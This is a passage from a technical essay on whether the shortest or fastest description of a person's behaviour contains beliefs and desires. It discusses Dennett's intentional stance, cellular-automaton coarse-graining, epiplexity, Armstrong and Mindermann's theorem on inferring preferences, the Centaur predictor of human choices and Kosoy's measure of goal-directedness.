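In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), Joseph Carlsmith estimated how much computing power would be enough to perform tasks as well as the brain does, given the right software, whether or not that software resembled a brain. He thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations per second would be enough, and gave less than a 10 per cent chance that it would take more than 10²¹. His estimate is about matching human abilities in general, not predicting one person, but it makes it plausible that a fast program could produce humanlike behaviour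 without simulating the brain's chemistry.

A time limit set by present hardware therefore excludes simulations of molecules but not simulations of spiking neurons, which also contain no explicit beliefs or desires. A neuron simulation is far too long to compete as a description of one person's record, but it may be short enough to compete as a description of a policy. Suppose an emulation predicted the person perfectly and took 5 × 10¹⁴ bits to describe. It would be shorter than an intentional program with a misfit of 0.1 bit per second once the policy covered about three million lifetimes of behaviour (own calculation), and a policy for every possible input covers vastly more than that. To exclude the emulation, a time limit per response would then have to be tighter than the limits of present hardware. This assumes that tracking spikes is accurate enough, which nobody knows.

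### Dennett's Martians

Dennett used predictors with no such limits to ask whether beliefs and desires are merely a convenience for slow thinkers. In "True Believers" he imagined Martians who could predict human behaviour from physics alone. Watching a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors, they could forecast the exact motions of his fingers on the telephone and the vibrations of his vocal cords. But countless other movements and sounds, made by him or by countless other people, would have placed the same order, and the market would have followed the same course afterwards. The Martians would miss this regularity if they followed only the particles.

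He also imagined a prediction contest between a Martian and an Earthling. They overhear a woman on the telephone telling her husband, who is bringing his boss home to dinner within the hour, to pick up some wine. The Earthling predicts that a car will soon stop in the drive and that two people will get out, one carrying a bottle. The Martian reaches the same prediction by calculating the paths of an enormous number of particles. Unless the Martian knows about beliefs and desires, the Earthling's success with so little information looks like magic to it.

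"Real Patterns" shows the same trade-off precisely in the Game of Life. Anyone can predict a Life grid perfectly by applying the rule to every cell. Someone who recognises gliders, small shapes that travel diagonally across the grid, can predict it with much less computation, but will be wrong when stray debris hits one. Programmers can in principle build a computer out of gliders and have it play chess. The quickest way to guess what that region of the grid will do is to look for the best move. Calculating it cell by cell would mean following a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand generations, or roughly 10¹⁸ cell updates (own calculation). The guess will sometimes be wrong, but most people would accept some errors to avoid that much computation.

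An obvious objection is that this makes beliefs depend on who is predicting. The stockbroker would have beliefs for us but not for the Martians, and he would gradually lose them as our computers improved. Dennett replied that using the intentional stance is optional, but whether it would work is an objective fact about the stockbroker, even if nobody tries it. He added that the Martians could hardly avoid the stance altogether, since they would have to treat themselves and one another as believers to do science or argue about their results.

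The reply seems right about the stockbroker, but it doesn't help a learner that chooses the shortest program. Such a learner selects only the best description it can find within its computing limits. With a Martian's computing power, it might well choose physics even though the data also contain another pattern.

Dennett also conceded that two observers may find different patterns in the same behaviour, one simpler and the other more accurate, and he thought there might be no further fact about which was correct. This would usually be harmless, but it matters for inferring values. In the canteen example, the onion soup might be a mistake under one pattern and an exception the person is happy to make under the other, and the learner has to choose between them to order lunch.

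In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, Biehl and Virgo (2022) ask whether someone who knows a system's physical dynamics could consistently read beliefs and goals into its states. (A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a standard mathematical model of acting towards a goal without seeing everything relevant.) Their method, which doesn't refer to a predictor, assigns each internal state a set of probabilities for facts the system can't observe. Whenever an input changes the state, the new probabilities must be those that Bayes' rule gives, and the system's outputs must be the best actions given those probabilities. Different physical states may represent the same belief, and the beliefs may be false.

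The test's result doesn't depend on computer speed, which is an advantage over comparing predictions. But the test requires exact Bayesian updating and optimal choices, and people manage neither. Biehl and Virgo don't claim that these requirements are realistic for living things. Passing also means little unless the goal is specific, since any action is optimal for an agent that values every outcome equally.

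### Predicting the result without the moves

Almost anyone can predict that Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, would beat a randomly chosen club player, because it is enough to know that he wants to win and is very good at chess. This prediction takes far less computation than Kasparov's own brain uses to produce the win. Very few people could predict his individual moves, and a person who could do so reliably would play about as well as he does.

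Encoding the expected result of a mismatched chess game takes far fewer bits than encoding the moves. Under the Elo rating system, a player rated 2,850 should score about 0.9996 points per game against one rated 1,500, so encoding the expected result takes less than a thousandth of a bit. If six moves were equally plausible at each of Kasparov's 40 turns, encoding his moves would take about 103 bits (own calculations). A physics simulation would have to produce the moves to reach the result.

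However, the ratings alone also predict the result, without any reference to desires. Beliefs and desires give better predictions than the ratings only when the situation changes. If Kasparov had agreed to let a child win an exhibition game, the ratings would still predict that he would win, but someone who knew what he wanted would predict a loss, again without knowing the moves. Predicting from beliefs and desires takes less computation than simulating physics, but it improves on statistics only when situations vary.

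### Exact shortcuts in cellular automata

Predictions about gliders or chess players can go wrong, but some systems allow a description that takes much less computation and is never wrong about what it covers. The physicist Stephen Wolfram suggested that many natural systems are computationally irreducible, which means finding their state after a million steps takes about as much work as running them for a million steps. Israeli and Goldenfeld replied in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* that in practice people want only coarse information, which may be predictable even when the details are not.

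Their longer paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, tests this on the 256 elementary rules. They divide the row into blocks of N cells and choose a projection, P, which gives each possible block a single coarse value. Several different blocks share a value, so P discards information. They then look for a new rule, B, that satisfies

P(A applied N times to the row) = B applied once to P(the row)

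for every possible starting row, where A is the original rule. In other words, running the system and then summarising it must give exactly the same result as summarising it first and running the summary.

Rule 146 looks random cell by cell. But if we group its cells into blocks of three, and count a block as black only if all three cells are black, the blocks follow rule 128. Under rule 128, a cell stays black only if it and both its neighbours are black, so black regions shrink from the edges. One block update replaces nine updates of single cells (own calculation). This coarser description predicts the shrinking of wide black regions exactly, but nothing else about the row.

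Israeli and Goldenfeld found a coarse version of 240 of the 256 rules. The exceptions were rules 30, 45, 106 and 154, with their mirror images and the versions that swap black and white. They suspect they only ran out of computing power, because the number of projections grows extremely fast with block size. Blocks of four cells can be projected onto two values in 65,534 non-trivial ways, and blocks of five in over four billion (own calculation).

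A summary can lose two kinds of detail. Some differences between blocks soon die out in the original system, so merging those blocks loses nothing about its long-term behaviour. Israeli and Goldenfeld could remove 1,131 of rule 110's 4,096 possible 12-cell blocks in this way. Other differences persist. In rule 146, replacing one triplet that isn't all black with another such triplet can alter the row indefinitely and at any distance, but the summary stays the same. Whether such details are worth keeping depends on what the observer wants to know.

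The count of 240 includes some useless summaries. Rule 110 can carry out any computation, and Israeli and Goldenfeld reduced it to rule 0, under which every cell immediately turns white. They chose a five-cell pattern that rule 110 never produces and recorded only whether it was present, which it never is after the first step. Like the claim that a lectern wants to stay where it is, this summary is accurate but uninformative.

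Rule 184 is more encouraging. It is a simple model of traffic in which a car moves right if the next cell is empty. A summary that records only the number of cars in each pair of cells can follow traffic jams and free-flowing traffic without tracking individual cars. Like a description of a human in terms of wants, this summary uses categories that don't appear in the original rule.

In a simulation of a person, the decoder is a projection of this sort, because it maps a vast number of particle states to the same value, "orders the soup". Beliefs and desires would be an exact summary only if they determined the person's next beliefs, desires and actions, or at least their probabilities, whatever the underlying particles were doing. They don't, since two people with the same beliefs and desires will behave differently if one has just had an anaesthetic. An intentional description of a person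 is therefore at best an approximate summary, and its misfit measures how far it falls short.

Israeli and Goldenfeld also found that many rules have several valid summaries. They conclude that the system determines which summaries work, and the observer chooses among them. This is close to Dennett's view of patterns, and a learner faces the same choice.

### Structure that only a bounded observer needs

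Israeli and Goldenfeld allowed a summary to drop whatever it couldn't predict. Finzi and colleagues keep all the data and ask how a limited predictor would best describe them. Among all models P that run within the time limit T, they choose the one that minimises

|P| + the average of log₂ 1/P(X)

where |P| is the length of the program in bits and X is the data, treated as random. This is the two-part sum of the minimum description length principle with a time limit added. The length of the winning program is the epiplexity of the data, written S_T. The average number of bits still needed to encode the data is their time-bounded entropy, H_T. Epiplexity thus measures how much structure a predictor with that budget should learn, and H_T measures what it should treat as chance.

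Nobody can search all programs, so Finzi and colleagues estimate both quantities by training neural networks. They estimate how many bits it takes to describe the training process that produces a network's weights, because counting the bits in the weights themselves would greatly exaggerate what the network has learned. To get this estimate, they use one network to teach another and add up how far their predictions differ at each step.

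In the main cellular-automaton experiment, the networks saw a starting row of 64 cells and had to predict the row 48 steps later. The test set contained 100 million tokens. For an unlimited observer, all 256 rules are about equally easy, since naming one takes eight bits and applying it takes 3,072 cell updates per example (own calculations). For the networks, they were very different:

| Rule | Behaviour | Structure learned (S_T) | Apparent randomness (H_T) |
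|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | periodic | little | little |
| 30 | seemingly random | almost none | the maximum |
| 54 | complex, partly predictable | a lot | moderate |

The networks learned rule 15 quickly and made no progress on rule 30. On rule 54 they kept improving as they used more computation. Rule 30 is also one of the 16 rules that Israeli and Goldenfeld failed to coarse-grain, while rules 15 and 54 are among the 240 they succeeded with. Because the two methods are different, this agreement is some evidence that both detect a real property of the rules, though three rules are too few to establish it.

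A limited observer can learn something even when it can't predict the particular case. Finzi and colleagues trained a network on the Lorenz system, three equations whose solutions trace a butterfly shape and are extremely sensitive to the starting point. They gave the network the starting point to 10 bits of precision and asked for the state at a time by which about 43 bits would have been lost (own calculation). The network predicted the state no better than one that wasn't given the starting point, but it learned the butterfly shape reasonably well. Similarly, someone who has no idea what a person will eat for lunch next Tuesday can still learn that it probably won't be meat.

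### What happens as the budget grows

A second experiment with rule 54 tested whether this structure depends on the budget. The networks had to predict 64 steps ahead. Some predicted the final row directly. Others first wrote out every fourth row, which let them simulate the automaton instead of finding shortcuts.

With little computation, the direct networks gave the shorter total description. As their budget rose, they learned more structure and the total fell. Beyond a certain amount of computation, the step-by-step networks suddenly did better, and the total description length and the epiplexity both dropped sharply. Finzi and colleagues think the direct networks had been learning about gliders and their collisions, while the step-by-step networks had discovered the short rule itself. They infer this from the description lengths, which measure how much the networks learned but not whether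 they learned about gliders.

The experiment is a small version of the choice between beliefs and physics. A predictor needs a long description full of objects that don't appear in the underlying rule until it reaches the threshold, after which those objects are unnecessary. For most of the range, more computing power led to a richer higher-level description, and only near the end did it make that description unnecessary. Going part of the way towards simulation, by writing out 2, 4 or 8 rows instead of 16, gave no advantage.

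Finzi and colleagues expect that observers with more computation will keep finding more structure in ordinary data, such as text and images. They accept that simulating basic physics might eventually give a much simpler model of such data, but they think the simulation would take more computation than any physical observer could have.

For a human life, that threshold is very far away. A computer running at 10²¹ operations a second for a year performs about 3 × 10²⁸ operations. That budget would have to double about 10 times to cover 80 years of electrical activity within neurons at Sandberg and Bostrom's estimate, 89 times to cover an approximate simulation of the body's atoms, and 289 times to cover one of the observable universe (own calculations). A learner could run detailed models of neurons long before it could simulate particles, so if beliefs and desires lose their advantage because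 computers improve, neuroscience is much more likely than physics to replace them.

A fixed time limit can exclude intentional descriptions too. In chess, the minimax rule follows every possible continuation to the end and picks the best move, on the assumption that both players want to win. It describes the players almost purely in terms of goals, and it is short, because the rules of chess fit in a few hundred bytes, as Finzi and colleagues note. But its running time grows exponentially with the size of the board. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, plays at a superhuman level with a realistic amount of computation, but its network has tens of millions of parameters. Similarly, a program that predicted people by working out their best action in every situation would need many shortcuts to run in time, and each shortcut would make the program longer.

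## Whether the cheapest fast description has beliefs and desires

Even if the simulated universe is excluded, beliefs and desires are only one of several fast descriptions. Another is a table of habits. Suppose the person in the canteen has porridge at every breakfast, which takes perhaps ten bits to state. The model that only separates meat from meatless dishes uses about 3 bits for each meatless meal, so the porridge habit saves about 1,100 bits over 365 breakfasts. That is more than the 1,006 bits saved by knowing that the person rarely eats meat (own calculations). A description in terms of desires could add that the person wants porridge in the morning, but this takes about as many bits and predicts the same breakfasts.

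The other rival is a learned predictor, such as a neural network trained on the choices of thousands of people. It can pick up habits, tastes and common mistakes without a separate part for any of them. A table of habits needs one lookup to produce an action, and a network needs a fixed amount of arithmetic. A description in terms of beliefs and desires needs a procedure to work out which action follows from them, and that procedure can be very slow.

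### The cost of planning

Go has about 2 × 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions. A program that looked for the best move by visiting each of them once would take at least 2 × 10⁵⁰ times as many steps as Lloyd's limit of 10¹²⁰ operations for the universe (own calculation). So any time limit low enough to exclude simulating the universe also excludes this program.

If anything, the count understates the computation the planner needs. Some versions of the rules forbid repeating an earlier position, so the best move can depend on how the game reached the current position. Following every line of play for 200 moves, with 200 options at each, would take about 10⁴⁶⁰ steps (own calculation).

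Levin complexity adds the logarithm of the running time to the program's length, and the same planner has a low total by this measure. Visiting every position adds about 566 bits, and following every line of play adds about 1,529. If the rules of Go and the search instructions take 4,000 bits, the planner that visits every position totals about 4,600 bits. As a description of winning play, this is more than 20,000 times shorter than the 10⁸ bits assumed earlier for the weights of AlphaGo's policy network. As a description of the moves the network actually makes, the planner also has a misfit of about 260 bits a game on the earlier assumptions, so its running time adds about as many bits as the misfit from two games (own calculations).

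Everyday choices can be just as demanding. With sixteen dishes to choose from at each meal, there are 2⁴⁰⁰, or about 2.6 × 10¹²⁰, ways to plan the next hundred meals, which cover just over a month. A program that compared every plan would need more steps than the universe could have performed (own calculation).

Nobody plans meals like that, and nobody needs to if their desires have a simple structure. Suppose a person's enjoyment of each meal depends only on that dish and the one before. A program can then work backwards from the last meal, keeping only the best continuation for each dish, which takes about 25,000 comparisons (own calculation). For desires without such a structure, the program has to accept mistakes and look only a few steps ahead, consider only a few options or use rules of thumb.

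An intentional description can meet a fixed time limit only if its planning is fast and imperfect. This can improve its fit, because people can't visit 10¹⁷⁰ positions either, and a planner that took the same shortcuts as the person would fit their behavior better than a perfect one. But some shortcuts are habits, which replace calculation with a ready-made response, such as having the curry when in doubt. A program with enough of these is mostly a table of habits with a few goals attached, and there may be no clear point at which it stops being an intentional description.

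### When agents plan for free

How a learner penalises planning time can decide the comparison before the learner has seen any behaviour. Orseau and colleagues consider a speed prior for devices, under which a device's weight falls as its running time grows, but they weight an agent only by the length of its utility function. An agent's weight therefore doesn't reflect the number of steps needed to work out its best actions, which may be enormous.

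As they point out, everything may then look like an agent. For example, a device of 10,000 bits that runs for 2⁶⁰ steps has a total complexity of 10,060 bits under S_Kt, the speed prior that Filan and colleagues proposed. The device can also be described as an agent whose only goal is to do what the device does. If turning the device into a goal takes 20 more bits, the agent's total is 10,020 bits, and the learner gives the agent description about a trillion times as much weight (own calculation).

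They suggest correcting this by giving a utility function of length ℓ the weight 2⁻²ˡ instead of 2⁻ˡ, which doubles the penalty for length. The table shows this correction applied to the same device, first using S_Kt and then S_Fast, Schmidhuber's version, which counts a program's length twice (own calculations).

| Prior for devices | Charge for the length of the goal | As a device, in bits | As an agent, in bits | Favoured |
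|---|---|---|---|---|
| S_Kt | once | 10,060 | 10,020 | agent, by 40 bits |
| S_Kt | twice | 10,060 | 20,040 | device, by 9,980 bits |
| S_Fast | twice | 20,060 | 20,040 | agent, by 20 bits |

With S_Kt, the correction can be much too large. Suppose a system really does plan, and its wants take 10,000 bits to list. The correction doubles its total as an agent to 20,000 bits. As a device, it needs a 1,000-bit interpreter, the same list of wants and 2⁶⁰ steps of planning, which add 60 bits. This totals 11,060 bits, so the learner classifies the system as a non-agent (own calculation). With S_Fast, the doubling only matches the way the prior already treats devices, and planning still adds nothing to an agent's total.

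Orseau and colleagues offer the doubling as an example of how to compensate, without deriving it, and it is hard to see a principle behind it. The agent was not penalized for time, and the correction penalizes it for length instead, although a short list of wants may need much more planning than a long one. It would be more consistent to penalize agents for their planning time as well.

Counting the agent's planning time also has a drawback. Counting time weakened the argument that any agent is also a device containing an interpreter, because the device's planning time was counted and the agent's was not. If both are counted, the device's description is again longer by at most the length of one interpreter, plus a few bits if the interpreter runs more slowly.

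### Wants that need no planning

A short, fast program may contain something labelled as a desire and still be useless for inferring values. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann prove a theorem to this effect in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They assume the learner already knows a person's policy perfectly and only has to split it into a reward and a planner. The reward scores every action in every situation between −1 and 1. The planner turns any reward into a policy, so it contains all of the person's rationality and irrationality. A planner p and a reward R are compatible with the policy π if p(R) = π.

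In the canteen, one compatible split gives a reward of 1 to whichever dish the person would choose from a menu and 0 to every other dish. The planner picks the dish with the highest immediate reward. This reproduces all the person's choices, including the eleven bowls of onion soup. But it makes every choice the best one, so ordering the soup can never be a mistake. A learner that used this split would keep ordering the soup for someone who wrongly thinks it is meatless.

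Reversing both signs gives another split, in which the dish the person chooses has a reward of −1 and the planner picks the dish with the lowest reward. The person eats the same meals, but in this split they hate what they eat and always get the worst dish available. The last of the three degenerate splits is the one mentioned earlier, in which the planner follows the policy blindly and the reward is always zero.

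Given the simplest compatible planner and reward, a short program can apply the planner to the reward to recover the policy, and another can put the policy into any of the three degenerate forms. A degenerate split is therefore at most c bits longer than the simplest split of any kind, where c is the combined length of these two programs. The theorem requires a programming language in which c is small. Someone could design a language in which a sensible split is a single 0 and everything else is very long, but they would have to know the sensible split already.

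The first degenerate split takes longer to run than the policy alone, because its planner has to check the reward of all sixteen dishes and each check runs the whole policy again. But sixteen runs instead of one add only 4 bits to Levin complexity (own calculation). In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann consider this measure and a harsher one, KT, which adds the number of steps instead of its logarithm. They conclude that neither removes the problem. The split with zero reward runs as fast as the policy, because its planner never uses the reward. For the other two, they allow the planner to read the reward's source code, so it can detect a wrapped policy and run it once.

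The proof for those two splits is only a sketch, and it depends on letting planners read code. If they couldn't, a planner that ran a million-step policy sixteen times rather than once would add about 15 million to KT (own calculation). The result would still hold for the split with zero reward.

A fixed time limit can even favour the degenerate splits, because they can use the fastest program for the policy, while a reasonable split has to reach the same actions by planning. If a Go player's policy came from a network, a split that ran the network with zero reward would fit within a modest limit, but one that rewarded winning and searched every position would not. Under Levin complexity, the program that searches every position could be by far the shorter way to produce perfect play, but a degenerate split could then wrap that program instead, for at most c more bits.

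Other restrictions on complexity do no better. Requiring a simple reward still allows the split with zero reward, and requiring a simple planner still allows the other two. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude all three, but a simple rule could divide situations into two groups and use a different degenerate split in each. Nothing suggests that a reasonable split would be simpler than this combination.

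Armstrong also published an informal version of the argument, and one reader proposed further requiring the planner to be quick to compute and to score much better than chance on the reward. The reader admitted that this tends to pick out simple intermediate goals instead of what the person wants. Another reader pointed out that someone who picks up a kitchen knife and makes a sandwich, when they could have stabbed themselves, presumably isn't trying to get the worst outcome. Armstrong replied that any particular reward is easy to reject, but that very many remain that are simpler than the right one.

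### Whether the shortest program already contains the wants

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the reasonable split is not the simplest. If it were, the theorem would matter less. Part of their case is that a reasonable split has to specify the size of every systematic error people make in every situation, which takes a lot of information. In one experiment they cite, thinking about the last digits of a social security number changed what people were willing to pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

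Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI researcher, replied with the same objection to this step, that the reasonable split may be complicated but no more complicated than the policy. If applying the reasonable planner to the reasonable reward is the simplest way to generate the policy, a search for the simplest split will find that pair first. Kokotajlo claimed only that the paper had not ruled out this hypothesis, not that he believed it. He also compared the problem to physics, where a preference for simplicity works well even though one can always invent strange laws and a strange starting state whose oddities cancel out.

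Armstrong answered that physicists are trying to predict what happens or would happen, which corresponds to finding the person's policy. Splitting the policy is a further step that no amount of data would settle. He added that a reasonable split also produces how far each action falls short of the best one, so its description must be at least as long as the shortest program that produces both the policy and these shortfalls. The shortfalls are trivial in the degenerate splits, where every action is perfect or every action is as bad as possible, but they are very complicated in a reasonable split, and nobody has found a simple way to derive them from the policy.

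That last point is weaker than it looks. If Kokotajlo's hypothesis were true, one could derive the person's errors from the policy by finding the shortest program for the policy and looking inside. But no general method can find shortest programs, so the derivation could exist without anyone having found it. The hypothesis has a different weakness. Simulating physics may well be a shorter way to generate the policy than any planner and reward. A time limit rules out the physics simulation, but the hypothesis then has to be that a planner and reward are the shortest *fast* way to generate the policy, and tables of habits and learned predictors are also candidates for that.

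A program's inner workings may still reveal a person's beliefs and desires, even though its length doesn't. In another appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann describe a woman named Alice who has a very strong hand at poker and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing and have concluded from his confident play that his hand is even better. Alice makes the same call in both cases, but the first program estimates the odds from the cards and the second from Bob's manner. Someone who could read the program could tell which Alice it described, provided that its variables meant what their names suggested, but the variables in a brain or a trained network don't come with names.

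### Centaur

Centaur is the most ambitious learned predictor of human choices so far. Binz, Akata and colleagues built it from Llama 3.1 70B, a language model with about 70 billion parameters, and describe it in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Nature, 2025). They first wrote out 160 psychology experiments in ordinary English, including the instructions and every choice each participant made. The resulting dataset, Psych-101, contains 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people. The tasks include picking between slot machines, remembering letters and deciding which of three objects is the odd one out.

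Centaur's training left Llama's own parameters unchanged, stored at four bits each. It adjusted only small added matrices, called adapters, which have 0.15% as many parameters as Llama. The model was trained only to predict the human choices in the dataset, in a single pass that took about five days on one chip.

Binz and colleagues compared it with unmodified Llama and with models that psychologists had designed for particular tasks. Many of these are small intentional descriptions of the cheap kind. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, set out a standard one, the Rescorla–Wagner model. For each slot machine it keeps an estimate V of the reward. After a choice brings a reward r, it updates the estimate:

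V ← V + α(r − V)

The model then chooses each machine with probability proportional to exp(βV). The estimates serve as beliefs, the person is assumed to want reward, and there is no planning beyond the next choice. With α = 0.5, β = 2.5 and both estimates starting at 0.5, one win on the first machine raises its estimate to 0.75 and gives a 65% probability of choosing it again (own calculation).

Centaur predicted new participants' choices better than the specialised models did in all but one of the experiments compared. The table gives the average number of bits each model uses to encode one choice, converted from the paper's natural-log units (own calculation).

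| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in familiar experiments | 0.63 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| A familiar task with a new story | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| A slot-machine task with a third option | 0.61 | 0.89 | 1.41 |
| Logical reasoning, absent from the training data | 2.38 | 2.77 | none |

The last row is less impressive than the others. Its questions came from a law school admission test. If each question kept the test's usual five answer choices, a model that gave every choice the same probability would need 2.32 bits, slightly fewer than Centaur (own calculation).

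Critics have asked what Centaur's predictions are based on. In most of the experiments, the instructions tell participants what to aim for, such as winning as many points as possible, so they are the closest thing in Centaur's input to a statement of desires. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) changed the input for the four tasks on which Centaur had done best. In one version, they removed the instructions and kept only the text describing what happened on each trial. In a second, they replaced the instructions with an order to press J every time. In a third, they deleted everything except the choices.

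Centaur's predictions became worse in every case, but they were still better than the specialised models' on all four tasks in the first two versions and on two of the four in the third. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur doesn't really understand the instructions and relies on statistical cues, such as whether a person tends to repeat the previous choice. The version with the false order is weak evidence for this, because the text still showed that the person had often pressed other keys, so a good predictor of that person should have ignored the order. The other two versions are more informative because, on some tasks, a network that never learned the goal predicted people better than models built around it.

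An outside commentator quoted in Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* thought Liu and Ding's work shifted the burden of proof but did not refute the wider programme, since it covered only four tasks and Centaur still did best with the full text. The article also notes that Liu and Ding did not address Centaur's success in unfamiliar situations.

Centaur has a different problem when it has to act on its own. In the usual test, it is given everything the person has done so far and predicts only the next choice. Namazova and colleagues instead fed Centaur's own choices back to it. In one task, the first of two slot machines paid out 80% of the time and the second 20%, and after fifty trials the odds were reversed. People switch machines within several trials of such a reversal. Centaur switched only weakly, and in some runs it stayed with the first machine to the end. Llama's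 choices followed the reversal more closely, even though Centaur had been better than Llama at predicting a simulated learner's choices on this task.

This can happen with a model that merely repeats the last choice. It predicts a person well on nearly every trial, because people seldom switch, but it never adapts when it makes choices on its own. Binz and colleagues had also tested Centaur by having it make its own choices, and their result was more favourable. On a task that involves exploring two slot machines, Centaur earned 54.1 points on average and people earned 52.8. Namazova and colleagues used the same task but found that Centaur didn't adjust its choices to the number of trials left in the way people do. Both results can be right, because two players can earn the same score in different ways.

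This matters more for a policy than for a record of behaviour, which provides the person's earlier choices as clues. When Centaur runs without those clues, it apparently reaches situations that the person's own choices would never lead to, and a policy covers those situations too.

Other critics accept the predictions but dispute what they show about the mind. O'Grady (2025), reporting for Science, describes objections that Centaur can recall far more digits than people can and react faster than is humanly possible. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls Centaur a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition, because it proposes no mechanisms. In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) described a well-known two-stage decision task to other language models without training them on it. These models predicted people's behaviour about as well as Centaur did,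 in some cases with no statistically significant difference. They argue that matching people's behaviour is therefore poor evidence that a model works as people do. They recall Norbert Wiener's remark that the best model of a cat is another cat, preferably the same one, and they don't ask for a perfect copy either.

Centaur could still be a short description, or even one in terms of beliefs and desires, if it didn't work the way a human does, since Dennett's intentional stance implies almost nothing about how a system works inside. But it is hard to infer values from Centaur because nobody has identified one part of it that represents what a participant wants and another that represents what the participant believes.

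Centaur may still help researchers find models that do have such parts. *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) used it to simulate participants for AI agents that build theories. The study then tested their theories on ten human experiments that were not used to build them. It concludes that such theories can generalise to people.

### Counting the weights

Centaur is a very poor description of its data by the simple two-part sum. Its seventy billion parameters take 2.8 × 10¹¹ bits at four bits each, and the adapters add about 1.7 × 10⁹ bits at sixteen bits per parameter. A plain list of all the choices in Psych-101, at two bits each, would take about 2.1 × 10⁷ bits. Centaur saves about 0.19 bits per choice compared with the specialised models, or 2 million bits over the whole dataset, if the averages for new participants hold throughout. At that rate, it would need about 1.5 × 10¹²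 choices to save as many bits as its weights take up, 140,000 times as many choices as Psych-101 contains (own calculations).

The verdict changes if the description doesn't list the weights. Suppose a sender has to transmit the choices to a receiver, and both start with the same copy of Llama and the same training program. The sender encodes the first batch of choices using Llama's predictions. The receiver decodes it, and both train their copies on that batch in exactly the same way. They then use the improved copies for the second batch, and repeat this until every batch is sent. At the end, the receiver has all the choices and Centaur, although the sender never transmitted its weights. This is called prequential or sequential coding. Its total length is the sum of the model's prediction losses on each batch before training on it, plus the length of the training program. Finzi and colleagues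 used a related method to measure the structure that networks learn.

Centaur suits this method because it was trained in a single pass through its data. Encoding every choice would take about 8.9 million bits with unmodified Llama and about 6.8 million with the finished Centaur, so the length of the sequential code should fall between the two. If Centaur reached its final accuracy steadily over the first tenth of the data, the total would be about 6.9 million bits. The specialised models need about 8.6 million, before counting their own code and fitted parameters (own calculations). On this estimate, Centaur's description is about a fifth shorter than theirs instead of thousands of times too long.

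However, this assumes that the receiver already has Llama. If the description has to include Llama's weights, Centaur's is longer than the specialised models' by as much as before. Sequential coding can remove those weights too, since the receiver could train Llama from scratch, but only if it has the training text. For a learner trained only on the choices in Psych-101, the specialised models should therefore give the shorter description. Centaur should give the shorter one for a learner that has already been trained on much of the internet, or has to describe it anyway. The same applied earlier to the laws of physics, which take too many bits to include just to describe one person's meals but add few for a learner that needs them for other reasons.

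Sequential coding also makes the description shorter but slower to run, because the receiver has to repeat the training. For Llama, training took roughly 10²⁵ operations, which adds about 83 bits under Levin complexity. A data centre performing 10²¹ operations a second would need about three hours (own calculations). So neither Levin complexity nor a time limit set by present hardware rules out a learned predictor of this kind, though such a time limit would rule out exhaustive planning.

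A far shorter description can match Centaur on a single experiment. In one study, participants saw four expert ratings for each of two products and chose between the products. For a case study in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, the researchers asked DeepSeek-R1, a language model that writes out its reasoning, to explain the choices. One of its explanations was that people picked the product with more positive ratings and broke ties by following the most reliable expert. This rule scored 181.7 and Centaur scored 72.5 on a measure of misfit that also penalises extra parameters, where lower is better.

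The researchers then examined the choices that Centaur predicted and the rule did not. In all of them, the person had chosen the product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. Replacing the strict tie-break with a weighted average of the two considerations lowered the score to 71.7. The new rule would fit in a few lines of code and needs almost no computation. It contains only ratings and weights. It can easily be read as describing someone who wants the better product and trusts some experts more than others, but it would make the same predictions about someone following a habit.

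## Measuring goal-directedness instead of seeking the shortest description

Description length can't distinguish a desire from a habit that predicts the same choices. Alternatively, the learner can keep whatever model predicts best, even a physics simulation that doesn't mention desires, and then search it for processes that are unusually good at achieving some simple goal. The simulation and the person's beliefs and desires are then no longer rival descriptions, because the learner looks for the beliefs and desires inside the simulation.

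Vanessa Kosoy, one of the two researchers behind infra-Bayesian physicalism, proposed a measure of goal-directedness that she calls goal-directed intelligence. It measures how much more complex a policy has to be than the goal it achieves. Checking only whether a policy is the best one for some goal wouldn't work, because every policy is best for the goal of following that very policy.

### Kosoy's definition

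Kosoy represents a policy by a program that runs once and writes out a circuit. At each time step, the circuit takes the latest input and the contents of its memory, and returns an action and new memory contents. She counts five costs:

- the length of the program
- the size of the circuit, which stands for running time
- the memory the circuit uses, or its depth if that is larger
- the time the program takes to write the circuit
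- the memory the program uses while writing it

For a neural network, writing the circuit corresponds to training and running it corresponds to use. The total complexity is

C = length + a × log₂(running time) + b × running memory + c × log₂(writing time) + d × writing memory

where a, b, c and d are prices that the designer sets, and any of them can be zero. Kosoy takes logarithms of the times, as Levin complexity does, so that searching for n bits costs about as much as stating them.

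The definition describes an agent by a utility function U and beliefs ζ about its environment. Describing the utility function takes C(U) bits, and describing the beliefs takes D(ζ₀‖ζ) bits, the amount by which they depart from a neutral starting point ζ₀. This starting point weights each possible environment by 2⁻ᶜ, where C is the environment's complexity. Beliefs that rule out something ζ₀ allows would take infinitely many bits to describe, so the measure never attributes dogmatic certainty to an agent.

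A policy π has goal-directed intelligence of at least g if there are some U and ζ for which

C(π′) ≥ D(ζ₀‖ζ) + C(U) + g

for every policy π′ that achieves at least as much expected utility as π, judged by the beliefs ζ. In other words, nobody can do as well as π with a policy that costs less than the goal and beliefs plus g bits.

Suppose a chess player wants to win and has certain beliefs about the rules and her opponents. The two policies that use the fewest resources while winning at least as often as she does are an exhaustive search and a trained network. Memory doesn't count as a resource here, and the time to run a policy counts the same as the time to write it out. The exhaustive search takes 2⁴⁰⁰ steps to run and at least as many to write out as a circuit. Counting 400 doublings for each gives a total of 800 (all figures are invented, and the total is my own calculation).

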